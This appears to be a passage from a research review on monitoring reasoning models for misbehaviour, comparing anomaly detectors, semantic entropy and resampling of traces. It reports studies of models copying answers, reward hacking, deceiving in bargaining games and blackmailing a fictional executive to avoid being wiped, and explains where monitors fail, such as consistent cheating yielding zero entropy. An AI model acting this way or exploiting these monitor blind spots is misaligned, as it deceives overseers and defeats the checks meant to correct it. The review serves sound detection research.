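Trajectory Guard instead reads the steps in order. One part of the network converts the task into 128 numbers, and another does the same for the sequence of steps. Training brings each task close to its own sequence and pushes it away from the sequences for other tasks. A decoder also tries to rebuild the sequence, as in an autoencoder. The two goals combine as

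total loss = mismatch between task and sequence + 0.5 × reconstruction error

The network learned from 5,752 normal runs. The table shows results on the runs that GPT-5 corrupted and on their normal counterparts. F1 combines precision and recall in one score.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest, averaged steps | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| One-class SVM, averaged steps | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
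| Variational autoencoder, averaged steps | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Prompted Gemini Flash 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Judging by its precision and recall, Trajectory Guard wrongly flagged about 5% or 6% of normal runs. It took 32 milliseconds per run, while the prompted Gemini monitor took about 600 and was slightly more accurate. Trajectory Guard caught 86% and 92% of the failures in two outside collections, but these contained no normal runs, so they can't be used to measure its false-alarm rate.

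Combining both parts of the training worked better than using either alone. On a separate validation set, F1 was 0.92 with both, 0.82 with only the matching of task and sequence, and 0.75 with only reconstruction. Matching is more relevant to diversity because it tests whether a plan suits its task rather than whether it resembles plans in general, so variety across tasks does less harm.

Advani did not test path diversity, but two results suggest that it could hinder the detector. An earlier version, which only matched tasks with plans, transferred badly between plans written as plain commands and plans written as structured code, so a change of format alone reduced its performance. The final version did worse on long runs, with an F1 of 0.87 for runs of 11 steps or more against 0.96 for runs of two to five. Long but valid sequences were harder to rebuild and caused more false alarms, so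 an honest route with more steps than usual could also be flagged by mistake.

### Scoring uncertainty instead of distance

Another approach needs no reference collection. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) adapted two OOD scores to detect wrong answers, which they call hallucinations. They treat each token a model writes as a choice among classes, one for every token in its vocabulary, and measure how close the choice was.

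One score, NCI, measures how well the model's internal state lines up with the direction that represents its preferred token. The other, fDBD, estimates how far that state would have to move before a different token became the preferred one:

distance ≈ (score of preferred token − score of alternative) / ‖difference between their weight vectors‖

The method rescales this distance and averages it, first over the likely alternatives and then over the whole response. A small average means the model was often close to writing something else. The table gives the AUC for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on commonsense questions (CSQA) and two sets of math problems (GSM8K and AQuA). Perplexity is a standard measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own text.

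| Detector | Samples compared | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap | 3 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Contradictions between samples | 3 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 3 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| NCI | 1 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| fDBD | 1 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The researchers argue that methods that compare samples struggle here because valid reasoning can take many paths. The results fit this explanation but do not establish it, because the experiments did not vary the number of paths and the main comparison used only three samples.

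A side experiment shows how hard it is to describe what is normal for a language model. NCI needs the average internal state over the training data, which are too large and diverse to sample reliably. An average from the CSQA training questions gave an AUC of 0.628, slightly below perplexity. A value calculated from the model's weights alone gave 0.661.

These scores could remain fairly reliable when reasoning paths vary, because the choice of method affects only a few tokens in a long trace. But they are poorly suited to detecting deliberate misbehaviour. A model that copies 45 from an answer file may assign high probability to every token it writes, so a detector of uncertainty would probably not flag the trace.

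### When misbehaviour is common

Distance and uncertainty are only indirect measures of misbehaviour, because a rare reasoning path can be honest and misbehaviour can be common. If a model copies the answer in 40% of its traces and the reference collection comes from the same model, the copies will form a large group. The next copy will then get a normal nearest-neighbour score, and a better embedding may only place the copies closer together.

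*Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly scores, describes this failure in detectors that assume anomalies are few and isolated. It also describes a gradual version, in which an attacker feeds a system slightly unusual data until it classifies the real attack as normal. Reinforcement learning could produce a similar shift without an attacker. If the checker accepts copied answers, training makes copying more frequent, and an operator who regularly refreshes the reference collection will add more copies each time. Comparing new traces with those from an earlier model that never copied would still expose the change, which is a reason to compare groups of traces instead of looking only for rare ones.

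## What does semantic entropy show when several reasoning paths are valid?

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. If a model reaches the same answer by several methods, its semantic entropy is zero, so varied reasoning alone does not raise the score, provided the calculation uses only the final answers and not the whole traces. Semantic entropy also cannot detect when a model is consistently wrong, or when it cheats and gets the same answer every time.

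### From samples to a number

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the measure because ordinary entropy counts every wording as a separate answer. A model that might write either "Paris" or "It's Paris" then looks uncertain about the capital of France, although both answers mean the same. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
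2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a smaller language model checks.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over groups.

The formula for the last step is

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Counted as three answers, these have an entropy of 0.94 nats. Once the first two merge, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. If the second answer were "Rome", nothing would merge and the figure would stay at 0.94. In a manual check of 300 answers, the grouping was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

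*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model might name the right protein variant in some samples and a different one in others. The paper also tested a simpler version that doesn't need the model's probabilities, in which p(c) is the share of samples in each group. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping step.

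### Eight handshake solutions

Suppose an investigator samples eight solutions to the handshake problem. Two multiply and halve, two add up the arrivals, and two count sides and diagonals. The last two split the people into two groups of five, then add the 10 handshakes within each group to the 25 between them. All eight reach 45, so that one meaning has probability 1 and the answer entropy is 0. Applying the same formula to the four equally common methods gives a path entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

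Now suppose one of the traces that should halve leaves out that step and answers 90. The answer entropy becomes

−(7/8) log₂(7/8) − (1/8) log₂(1/8) ≈ 0.54 bits

A standard identity connects the two kinds of variety:

H(path, answer) = H(answer) + H(path | answer)

The left side is the entropy of whole traces if the investigator describes each trace by its method and answer. The last term is the variety of methods among samples with the same answer. The table compares the four-method model with one that always tries to halve.

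| Eight samples | H(answer) | H(path given answer) | H(path, answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method, all answer 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One method, one answers 90 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Four methods, all answer 45 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Four methods, one answers 90 | 0.54 | 1.71 | 2.25 |

An alarm that triggers when answer entropy exceeds 0.5 bits goes off in both cases with a wrong answer and in neither of the other two. Adding more methods that lead to 45 would not change these results, because they raise only the second term.

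An alarm on whole traces with the same threshold also goes off for the four-method model when every answer is right. The operator could prevent this by raising the threshold above 2 bits, but the alarm would then miss the error in the one-method model. The error also raises entropy less when the traces are varied, by 0.25 bits instead of 0.54. And if the calculation treats every rewording as a new trace, as effective entropy does, eight differently worded solutions always score the maximum of 3 bits.

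Liu, Pourreza and colleagues object to comparing samples because valid reasoning can take many paths. This objection should therefore apply only to methods that compare the reasoning along with the answers.

In practice, path diversity and answer diversity may rise together. If a model makes more mistakes with methods it rarely uses, adding those methods also raises answer entropy. An alarm would then be justified because the answers are less reliable.

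The separation also requires a task with one final answer. Farquhar and colleagues had this problem when they tested biographies written by GPT-4. A regenerated sentence often covered a different subject, such as the person's family instead of their profession, so the entropy could be high even when the model was consistent about the facts. They therefore split each biography into separate claims, had a language model write questions about each claim, and measured the entropy of the answers.

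Software raises a similar difficulty because two correct programs can differ in what they do as well as in how they are written. Researchers could group programs by whether they pass the tests, but that would put programs that cheat on the tests in the same group as correct ones.

Even short answers can be hard to group by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television service was launched, and the method wrongly predicted a confabulation because it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups.

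### How many valid paths do models use?

Most models probably show less variety than four equally common methods. The strategy counts by Lee and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues averaged roughly two valid paths per mathematics problem. In Fu and colleagues' counts, one strategy accounted for more than half of the correct solutions.

Path entropy is lower when some methods are used more often than others. The invented set of 64 handshake solutions described earlier, split 56, 6 and 2 among three methods, has a path entropy of only 0.65 bits. That is still more than the 0.54 bits added by one wrong answer in eight, so even this modest variety could set off an alarm based on the entropy of whole traces.

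An investigator needs to sample with some randomness to see these alternatives. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's possible lines of reasoning collapse into a "single brittle script" if it always writes the most probable next token. They also report that methods that combine several reasoning paths become less accurate under this setting.

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, He, Liu and Sanchez (2026) used the answers-only version to choose worked examples for later prompts. They sampled several traces per question, computed the entropy of the final answers, and kept traces from low-entropy questions. On four sets of mathematics problems, between 91% and 100% of the answers they kept were right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, about 1 in 12 of the kept answers was wrong. The filter allows any solution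 method, but it cannot remove a trace that reaches the right answer by an invalid derivation, a risk that He and colleagues acknowledge.

### When falling entropy means progress

Semantic entropy compares finished samples, but researchers can also measure how a model's uncertainty changes within a single trace. They stop the trace at several points, have the model finish it many times from each point, and record the final answers. If the entropy of these answers is lower at later points, the model is settling on an answer, though not necessarily the right one.

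Suppose the answers 45 and 90 are equally likely at first, so the entropy is 1 bit. The model then writes "10 × 9 = 90", and the probability of answering 90 rises to 0.9. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits, but the probability of the right answer, 45, also falls, from 0.5 to 0.1.

Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, state the condition under which a fall in entropy is a good sign. Among steps that reduce the answer entropy, the correct answer must become more likely on average:

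E[ log( p(correct after the step) / p(correct before the step) ) | entropy fell ] > 0

The step in the example contributes log(0.1 / 0.5), or about −1.6, so it counts against the assumption. The researchers prove that falling entropy alone does not guarantee the condition. They argue that the connection must come from training. Pre-training on ordinary text teaches a model to produce predictable continuations, whether or not they are true, whereas fine-tuning on correct solutions and reinforcement learning both favour reasoning that leads to right answers.

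Testing the assumption at every step would take too much computing power, so the paper reports a correlation measured within each trace. The correlation is positive if the correct answer tends to become more probable as the entropy falls. The table gives the average correlation for some of the 16 models on GSM8K and on algebra problems from MATH, a competition dataset.

| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH |
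|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Pre-training only | −0.30 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Pre-training only | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Pre-training only | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled | Fine-tuned, with reinforcement learning | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Fine-tuning strengthened the correlation in nearly every comparison, although the Qwen models already had a fairly strong one on easier problems. On MATH, the correlation was weak or negative for most models, which the researchers attribute to the problems being too hard for many of them.

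That explanation is less convincing for DeepSeek-R1-Distilled, which was built for reasoning and had the second-highest correlation on GSM8K but the lowest on MATH. The limit on response length may also be a cause. A companion study of the same 16 models stopped traces at 600 tokens, and both studies counted unreadable output as a separate answer. If the same limit applied here, a model that reasons at length could become increasingly certain to reach the limit before giving an answer.

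The companion study, *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026), replaces the single entropy figure with the probability of every candidate answer at each point in the trace. This sequence is the answer-distribution trajectory. A model that gives the answer 45 a probability of 0.9 and the answer 90 a probability of 0.1 has the same entropy as one with the two reversed, but the trajectory shows which answer has the higher probability.

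The researchers sampled one trace per question and estimated the probabilities every 16 tokens from 16 continuations. Traces for the same question with similar entropy curves could still differ in which answer led and whether the correct answer ever led. Some traces were rescues, in which the correct answer started behind and finished in front. In what the researchers call escapes, the correct answer lost an early lead. Models with similar accuracy could have quite different proportions of rescues and escapes.

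About two-thirds of the variance in the number of competing answers was between traces from the same model on the same benchmark. This figure does not measure path diversity because each question had only one trace, so it includes differences between questions. A trajectory might still help a monitor find where to look in a trace. If the probability of 45 jumps to nearly 1 just after the model opens a file, that passage deserves attention, although honestly working out the answer can cause a similar jump.

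Token entropy takes less compute to track because it needs no extra continuations. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025) averaged it over each step of traces on the AIME 2025 competition. In correct traces it fluctuated early and then declined towards zero, while in incorrect ones it stayed flat and noisy. However, a low average was not a reliable sign of a right answer. The lowest-entropy trace out of five from Qwen3-8B was correct 60% of the time, compared with 67% for an average trace. Choosing the trace with the fewest abrupt changes did slightly better than average, at 69%.

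### When every sample is wrong

If all eight handshake traces omit the halving step, they all end in 90 and the semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not cover consistent errors like this.

In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested a system that sampled five answers from a small model and passed the question to a larger one if their semantic entropy was too high. Gemma3-1B was wrong on 35% to 60% of questions, depending on the benchmark, but it gave its wrong answers so consistently that the system never passed a question to the larger model. The test sets had at most 50 questions each, so the error rates are rough.

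Common misconceptions cause the same problem. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an average semantic entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. Entropy was higher for wrong answers, as expected, but the AUC was only 0.58.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often the blind spot occurs. Ten samples from a model trained to follow instructions all fell into one group for 40% of TruthfulQA questions when answers were grouped by shared words, and for 79% when they were grouped by embeddings. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUC on them is exactly 0.5. More random sampling barely helped. Token entropy was still somewhat informative, with an AUC of 0.603.

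Post-training seems to cause much of this uniformity, but the amount varies widely between models. Liu found that Qwen3-14B's answers formed a single group for 1.0% of questions before post-training and 28.5% after. For other post-trained models, the rate was between 0.5% and 5.5%. In one series of models, most of the increase came during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Post-training can therefore make a fall in entropy within a trace better evidence of progress, but it can also leave too little disagreement between samples for semantic entropy to measure. RLVR may also reduce this disagreement, since the ProRL model discussed earlier gave much less varied answers than the model it started from.

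Semantic entropy is also less reliable on harder questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) found it the best single method on trivia questions, with an AUC of 0.826, but every method did much worse on a set of medical questions. On hard questions in *Pinocchio* (2026), its AUC was 0.479 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 0.489 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered only about a quarter of them correctly. Even with ten samples from each model, agreement between samples was no evidence of a right answer on these questions.

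### Can it detect misbehaviour?

Cheating can lower semantic entropy and so make a model look more reliable. Suppose a model that works honestly gives the correct answer, 45, in 70% of its runs and answers 90 in the rest, which gives an entropy of 0.88 bits. If it starts to copy the correct answer from a file in half its runs, the share of wrong answers falls to 15% and the entropy to 0.61 bits. If it copies every time, the entropy is zero.

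Semantic entropy could reveal copying if the file contained a wrong answer, which an investigator could plant, much as in the hint tests. If the file contained 54 and the correct answer were 45, a model that copied 54 in half its runs and worked out 45 in the rest would have an entropy of 1 bit. A model that always copied 54 would still have an entropy of zero, but its wrong answer would reveal the copying.

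The nearest published test concerns jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model produce harmful material it would normally refuse to provide. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes the study, in which AI agents did most of the research and people corrected some of it. The hypothesis was that a jailbreak would make a model refuse in some samples and comply in others, raising semantic entropy. Across two model families and two benchmarks, the method missed 85% to 98% of the jailbreak prompts. Simpler measures of consistency did better, and the results varied sharply with small changes to the settings.

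Between 73% and 97% of the misses occurred because the model gave nearly the same refusal every time. A model that always refuses has behaved well, so these misses are weak evidence of whether semantic entropy can detect misbehaviour. But they show that it detects disagreement between responses rather than the attack itself, so a model that complied every time would also have low entropy.

No published study appears to have tested semantic entropy as a detector of deception or reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues excluded models that "lie" in pursuit of a reward, arguing that such behaviour has a different cause and needs a separate method. A test on deception would also need reliable labels, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers lack clear examples of models being deceptive and honest. Copied answers would be easier to study, because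 researchers can check a log of the files the model opened to see which runs had access to the answer.

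## What can repeated samples reveal that one trace cannot?

Unlike a single trace, repeated samples show how often a model misbehaves on a task. Regenerating a trace from different points can also show where the misbehaviour began, which one trace alone does not. Both methods need a model that misbehaves in some runs but not others. Ordinary sampling often produces this variation without special training, but variation among honest methods can't replace it.

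### How resampling works

An investigator can run the same prompt from the start many times and count the outcomes. If a model copies the handshake answer in 3 of 20 runs, its estimated rate of copying is 15%.

The investigator can also regenerate a trace from partway through, as in the studies that tracked answer entropy within a trace. Suppose a trace begins "There are 10 people. The folder has an answer file. I'll open it." If 10% of new continuations copy the answer when they start after the first sentence, 40% after the second and 95% after the third, then the decision to open the file has the largest effect, raising the rate by 55 percentage points. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used an early version of this method and found that sentences that make plans or express uncertainty tend to affect the outcome more than sentences that calculate or recall facts.

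### Does a stated motive drive the decision?

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that one trace is not enough to explain a model's decision, because it is only one of many the model could have written. Their main test, which Anthropic researchers devised earlier, makes the model an email assistant at a fictional company. The model reads that an executive will wipe it at 5pm and is having an affair. In some runs, it writes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" and then resorts to blackmail. Someone who read only one such trace would naturally take survival to be the motive.

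The researchers collected 20 blackmail traces from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations from each sentence. They sorted the responses into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail, and measured

importance of a sentence = D_KL(outcomes without the sentence ‖ outcomes with it)

where D_KL is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of outcomes have the same distribution.

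Removing a sentence once is often not enough to measure its effect, because the model may write the same idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea stopped coming back, and called the number of attempts its resilience. They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned. Self-preservation statements had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about one to four attempts, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome that starts at 50%, this would be a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that formulated a plan had a larger effect.

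The researchers call this a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether self-preservation influences the models, since a model's internal processing may differ from its text. A monitor needs sentences that predict blackmail, even if they don't cause it. The experiment did not test prediction, because every trace it started from had ended in blackmail.

Resampling can also expose an influence that the trace never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They pasted longer and longer openings of each trace into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 answers from each opening. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. The hinted model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests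 it reconsidered less. A monitor that looks for one incriminating sentence could easily miss a bias spread across many sentences.

An investigator also learns more by regenerating text than by editing it by hand. When the researchers inserted handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern into blackmail traces, the blackmail rate barely changed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. But this method requires the model to have some chance of writing such a sentence, so an investigator can learn little from it if the model always reasons in the same way.

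### Where a trace turns towards deception

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, measured the turn towards deception sentence by sentence. They built five situations in which the model could gain by deceiving: a bluffing card game, a maze in which the guide earns money for each instruction, investment advice on commission, a used-car sale and a negotiation over a job offer. No prompt told the model to deceive. In most cases a program could label the outcome from hidden facts, such as which cards the model had actually played.

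The researchers sampled several runs from each starting point and kept one honest run and one deceptive run. They then fixed a trace up to sentence k, sampled 50 continuations and calculated

deception rate after sentence k = deceptive continuations / 50

They counted a change of more than 30 percentage points at one sentence as a commitment to deception or honesty. Sampling error alone would rarely cause such a change, because the standard error of the difference between two of these rates is at most about 10 points. They used about 12,500 deceptive and 12,500 honest traces from each model.

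| Model | Deceptive traces with a sharp rise | Average position of first sharp rise | Honest traces with a sharp fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% of the way through | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% |

The researchers found no single turning point in many deceptive traces. They tested only about 14 or 15 points per trace, so they may have skipped the sentence where the deception rate jumped. The rate may also have started high or risen in smaller steps.

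People could often see why a sharp rise occurred. When crowd workers read traces that stopped just before the critical sentence, the majority predicted deception in 26.1% of them. When the traces included that sentence, the majority predicted deception in 78.7%. A classifier that only counted words did about as well as chance in situations it had not been trained on, with an AUC between 0.47 and 0.54. So the critical sentences have no common vocabulary, but a monitor that takes their meaning into account might still recognise them.

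The labels are less reliable in the maze, where any direction off the shortest route counts as deceptive, so a guide that misreads the map would get the same label as one that lies for money.

### Are deceptive answers less stable?

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave models from the Gemma, Qwen, Olmo and Gemini families moral dilemmas with one honest option and one deceptive one. In one dilemma, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models were generally more honest when they reasoned before answering.

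The researchers sampled five traces per dilemma and compared the first answer with the other four. Deceptive answers changed to honest ones far more often than the reverse. Yuan and colleagues see this as evidence that deception is an unstable state, but simple arithmetic can explain the difference. The five samples are interchangeable, so a deceptive answer followed by an honest one is exactly as likely as the reverse order. It follows that

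share of deceptive answers × their flip rate = share of honest answers × their flip rate

If 80% of answers are honest, deceptive answers must flip four times as often as honest ones when resampled, whatever the reason for the deception. The resampling result therefore adds little beyond the fact that deception was less common.

Other tests in the paper avoid this problem, with mixed results. The researchers took the internal states at the end of two traces with the same answer and moved gradually from one state to the other. In Gemma-3-12B, the answer's probability stayed above one half on every path between honest traces, but on only 84% of paths between deceptive ones. In Qwen-3-4B, it stayed above one half on every path of both kinds until the researchers added noise.

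The paper also shows that a reader of one trace can miss deception. Gemini 3 Flash read traces from Gemma-3-27B, cut off before the decision, and predicted how they would end. It was right for about 97% of the honest traces and 53% of the deceptive ones. The researchers call the second figure no better than chance, but a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of the honest traces, and Gemini flagged only about 3%. Its warnings were usually right, but it missed nearly half of the deception. Repeated sampling can still measure how often a model chooses the deceptive option in such cases, because it counts decisions and does not depend on readable reasons.

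### How much is another sample worth?

Samples that tend to have the same outcome carry less information than their number suggests. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of samples and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two. Sixteen samples are worth 1.1 independent ones at ρ = 0.9 and 6.4 at ρ = 0.1. However many samples an investigator draws, they are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones.

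Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that whether a model with narrow reasoning has a high ρ depends on what an investigator is estimating. Separate runs on one prompt are independent draws. In records of a 1-billion-parameter model that attempted 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions, they estimated a correlation within problems of just 0.0007. Attempts are correlated when the investigator estimates performance across many problems, because two attempts at the same problem share its difficulty. On two mathematics benchmarks, this correlation was between 0.4 and 0.6. For estimating average accuracy, 10,000 attempts at each problem gave only about as much information as two independent ones.

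The same distinction matters for misbehaviour. Behaviour that occurs 5% of the time appears at least once in 20 independent samples with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Two models can both cheat in 5% of runs overall, one because it has a 5% chance of cheating on any task and the other because it always cheats on 5% of tasks and never on the rest.

| Model | ρ | Chance of seeing a cheat in 20 runs of one random task | Chance in one run of each of 20 random tasks |
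|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats 5% of the time on every task | 0 | 64% | 64% |
| Always cheats on 5% of tasks | 1 | 5% | 64% |

Repeating a task is therefore useful when the model's behaviour varies between runs. Otherwise, the investigator should try more tasks that differ substantially from one another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that many safety tests generate their prompts from a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a within-template correlation of ρ = 0.1, 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 290 independent ones.

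Twenty clean samples are weak reassurance, because they are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of up to 14% at the 95% confidence level. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, an investigator needs 59 independent samples if it occurs in 5% of samples and 299 if it occurs in 1%.

Asking a monitor about the same trace several times is a poor alternative to sampling the model again. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven language models judge ten times whether each answer matched a reference. On the set where half the answers were right, the correlation between a model's repeated judgments of the same answer (ρ) was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A monitor that misunderstands an unfamiliar solution will probably misunderstand it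 again.

### What a majority vote hides

The best-known use of repeated samples is self-consistency, introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The model solves a problem several times, and the method selects the most common final answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that different correct routes lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on grade-school mathematics, with diminishing returns from further samples.

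A vote across samples can only find the answer the model gives most often. In the records of 256 attempts per problem, Bay and Yearick found at least one correct answer for 88% of problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%. The result of the vote changed little after 64 samples. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to select it.

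Voting is also the wrong way to find rare misbehaviour, because it discards the minority. If the model works out the answer, 45, in 19 handshake traces and copies it in one, the vote is unanimous and the result doesn't show the copying. A monitor needs to keep all 20 traces and examine the exception.

### Does the variety need special training?

The experiments above needed only ordinary sampling randomness to produce varied traces. Merrill and Srivastava obtained about 50,000 deceptive traces and as many honest ones from shared starting points, without training any model for diversity. An investigator can also increase variety by loosening the sampling settings. In a side test on one model, this reduced the average similarity between alternative next sentences from 0.75 to 0.44, where 1 means identical, and lengthened the reasoning from 381 to 558 tokens. The similarity measure relies on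 embeddings, so some of the added variety may be in the wording rather than the reasoning.

Both resampling studies selected cases where the outcome varied. Merrill and Srivastava kept a starting point only if it produced both honest and deceptive runs. Macar and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B for an experiment on job applications because its answers varied a lot. They used eight prompts on which it recommended an interview in 46% of runs on average, and compared candidates whose résumés differed only in names that suggested ethnicity and gender. On average, differences in which reasons appeared in the traces accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and white men. Rejecting a single candidate as overqualified looks reasonable, and the bias becomes visible only across hundreds of traces. If the model had rejected every candidate, there would have been no variation in decisions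 for the method to explain.

Independent samples can still be very similar. If a model counts handshakes by halving a double count in 95% of its runs, most sets of 20 independent samples will contain at least 18 that use this method. Training for path diversity could increase the number of methods, but an investigator who wants to compare honest work with cheating needs some runs of each. A model whose samples show three valid ways to count handshakes may never copy the answer, or it may copy it in every run and write one of the three derivations for show. Extra methods help more with checking whether an answer is right. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, majority votes improved when the samples covered four approaches.

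### Telling a cheat from another honest method

If a model answers a handshake problem 20 times, one trace might count the sides and diagonals of a polygon and another might copy the answer. The two are equally rare, so their frequency can't distinguish them, and a person or monitor still has to read them and judge what they mean.

More samples also mean more chances for a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless traces, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one trace in 18% of harmless batches of 20. If more varied reasoning raises the error rate to 2% per trace, the share of batches flagged rises to 33%. An investigator could require several flags before acting, but would then miss misbehaviour that appears in only one trace.

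However, comparing sessions can make them easier to judge. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested monitors on 517 synthetic software sessions, of which 249 were harmless and the rest contained reward hacking. GPT-5.2's Macro-F1 score was 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it judged them in groups. Moving from single sessions to groups of five produced most of the improvement, and groups of ten added less.

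The sessions in a group came from different tasks, so the harmless ones varied widely, but comparing sessions still helped. Monitors were also better at identifying the type of cheating when 90% of the group was harmless than when 25% was. This is encouraging for diverse reasoning, but the experiment did not include repeated runs of the same problem, and variation between tasks may be easier to interpret than several methods for one task.

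### When every sample does the same thing

Comparing samples, like measuring semantic entropy, misses misbehavior that a model repeats in the same way every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the equivalent problem with honest mistakes. They sampled 15 answers to each factual question and separated the errors that the model repeated every time from those that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more.

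Path diversity would not necessarily help here, since several methods can share a false assumption. Trying another model may be more useful. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B always made the same error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made that error on only 9.6%. An investigator can also change the task, for instance by removing the answer file and checking whether the model still reaches 45.

### Auditing a model and judging one action

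An audit measures how often a model misbehaves and under what conditions, so it can take days and use thousands of samples. Sentence-level resampling takes especially heavy computation, since 100 continuations from each sentence of a 50-sentence trace add up to 5,000. Merrill and Srivastava used about 24 graphics processors for six weeks and generated 91.5 billion tokens, or roughly 900,000 for each trace they analysed. They saved some computation by searching for the part of the trace where the deception rate changed most. Using fewer continuations would save more but reduce accuracy. With 10 per sentence instead of 50, the share of large jumps located to within one sentence fell from 94% to 74%. Macar and colleagues say the computation their method requires currently makes it better suited to offline analysis than to real-time monitoring.

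A live monitor has to judge the action the model is about to take. Other samples show what the model might have done, so a trace that copied the answer is still a problem even if 19 others solved the task honestly. Drawing 20 samples for every action would also take about 20 times as much computation, and an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't simply return to its earlier state.

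Resampling only after an alarm takes less compute, and Korbak and colleagues suggested it as a way to tolerate false alarms. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of samples, and the monitor catches 75% of the cheating and wrongly flags 1% of honest work. If the system replaces every flagged sample until one passes, only 1.3% of accepted samples contain cheating, and the system needs about 5% more samples. Doubling the false-alarm rate to 2% barely changes either figure, so in this example some extra alarms on unfamiliar honest reasoning would do little harm.

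The calculation works because the model can usually produce an honest sample. If it cheats every time, the system will keep drawing samples until the monitor misses a cheat. Even if it cheats only occasionally, the cheats that get through will be the ones this monitor is worst at recognising.

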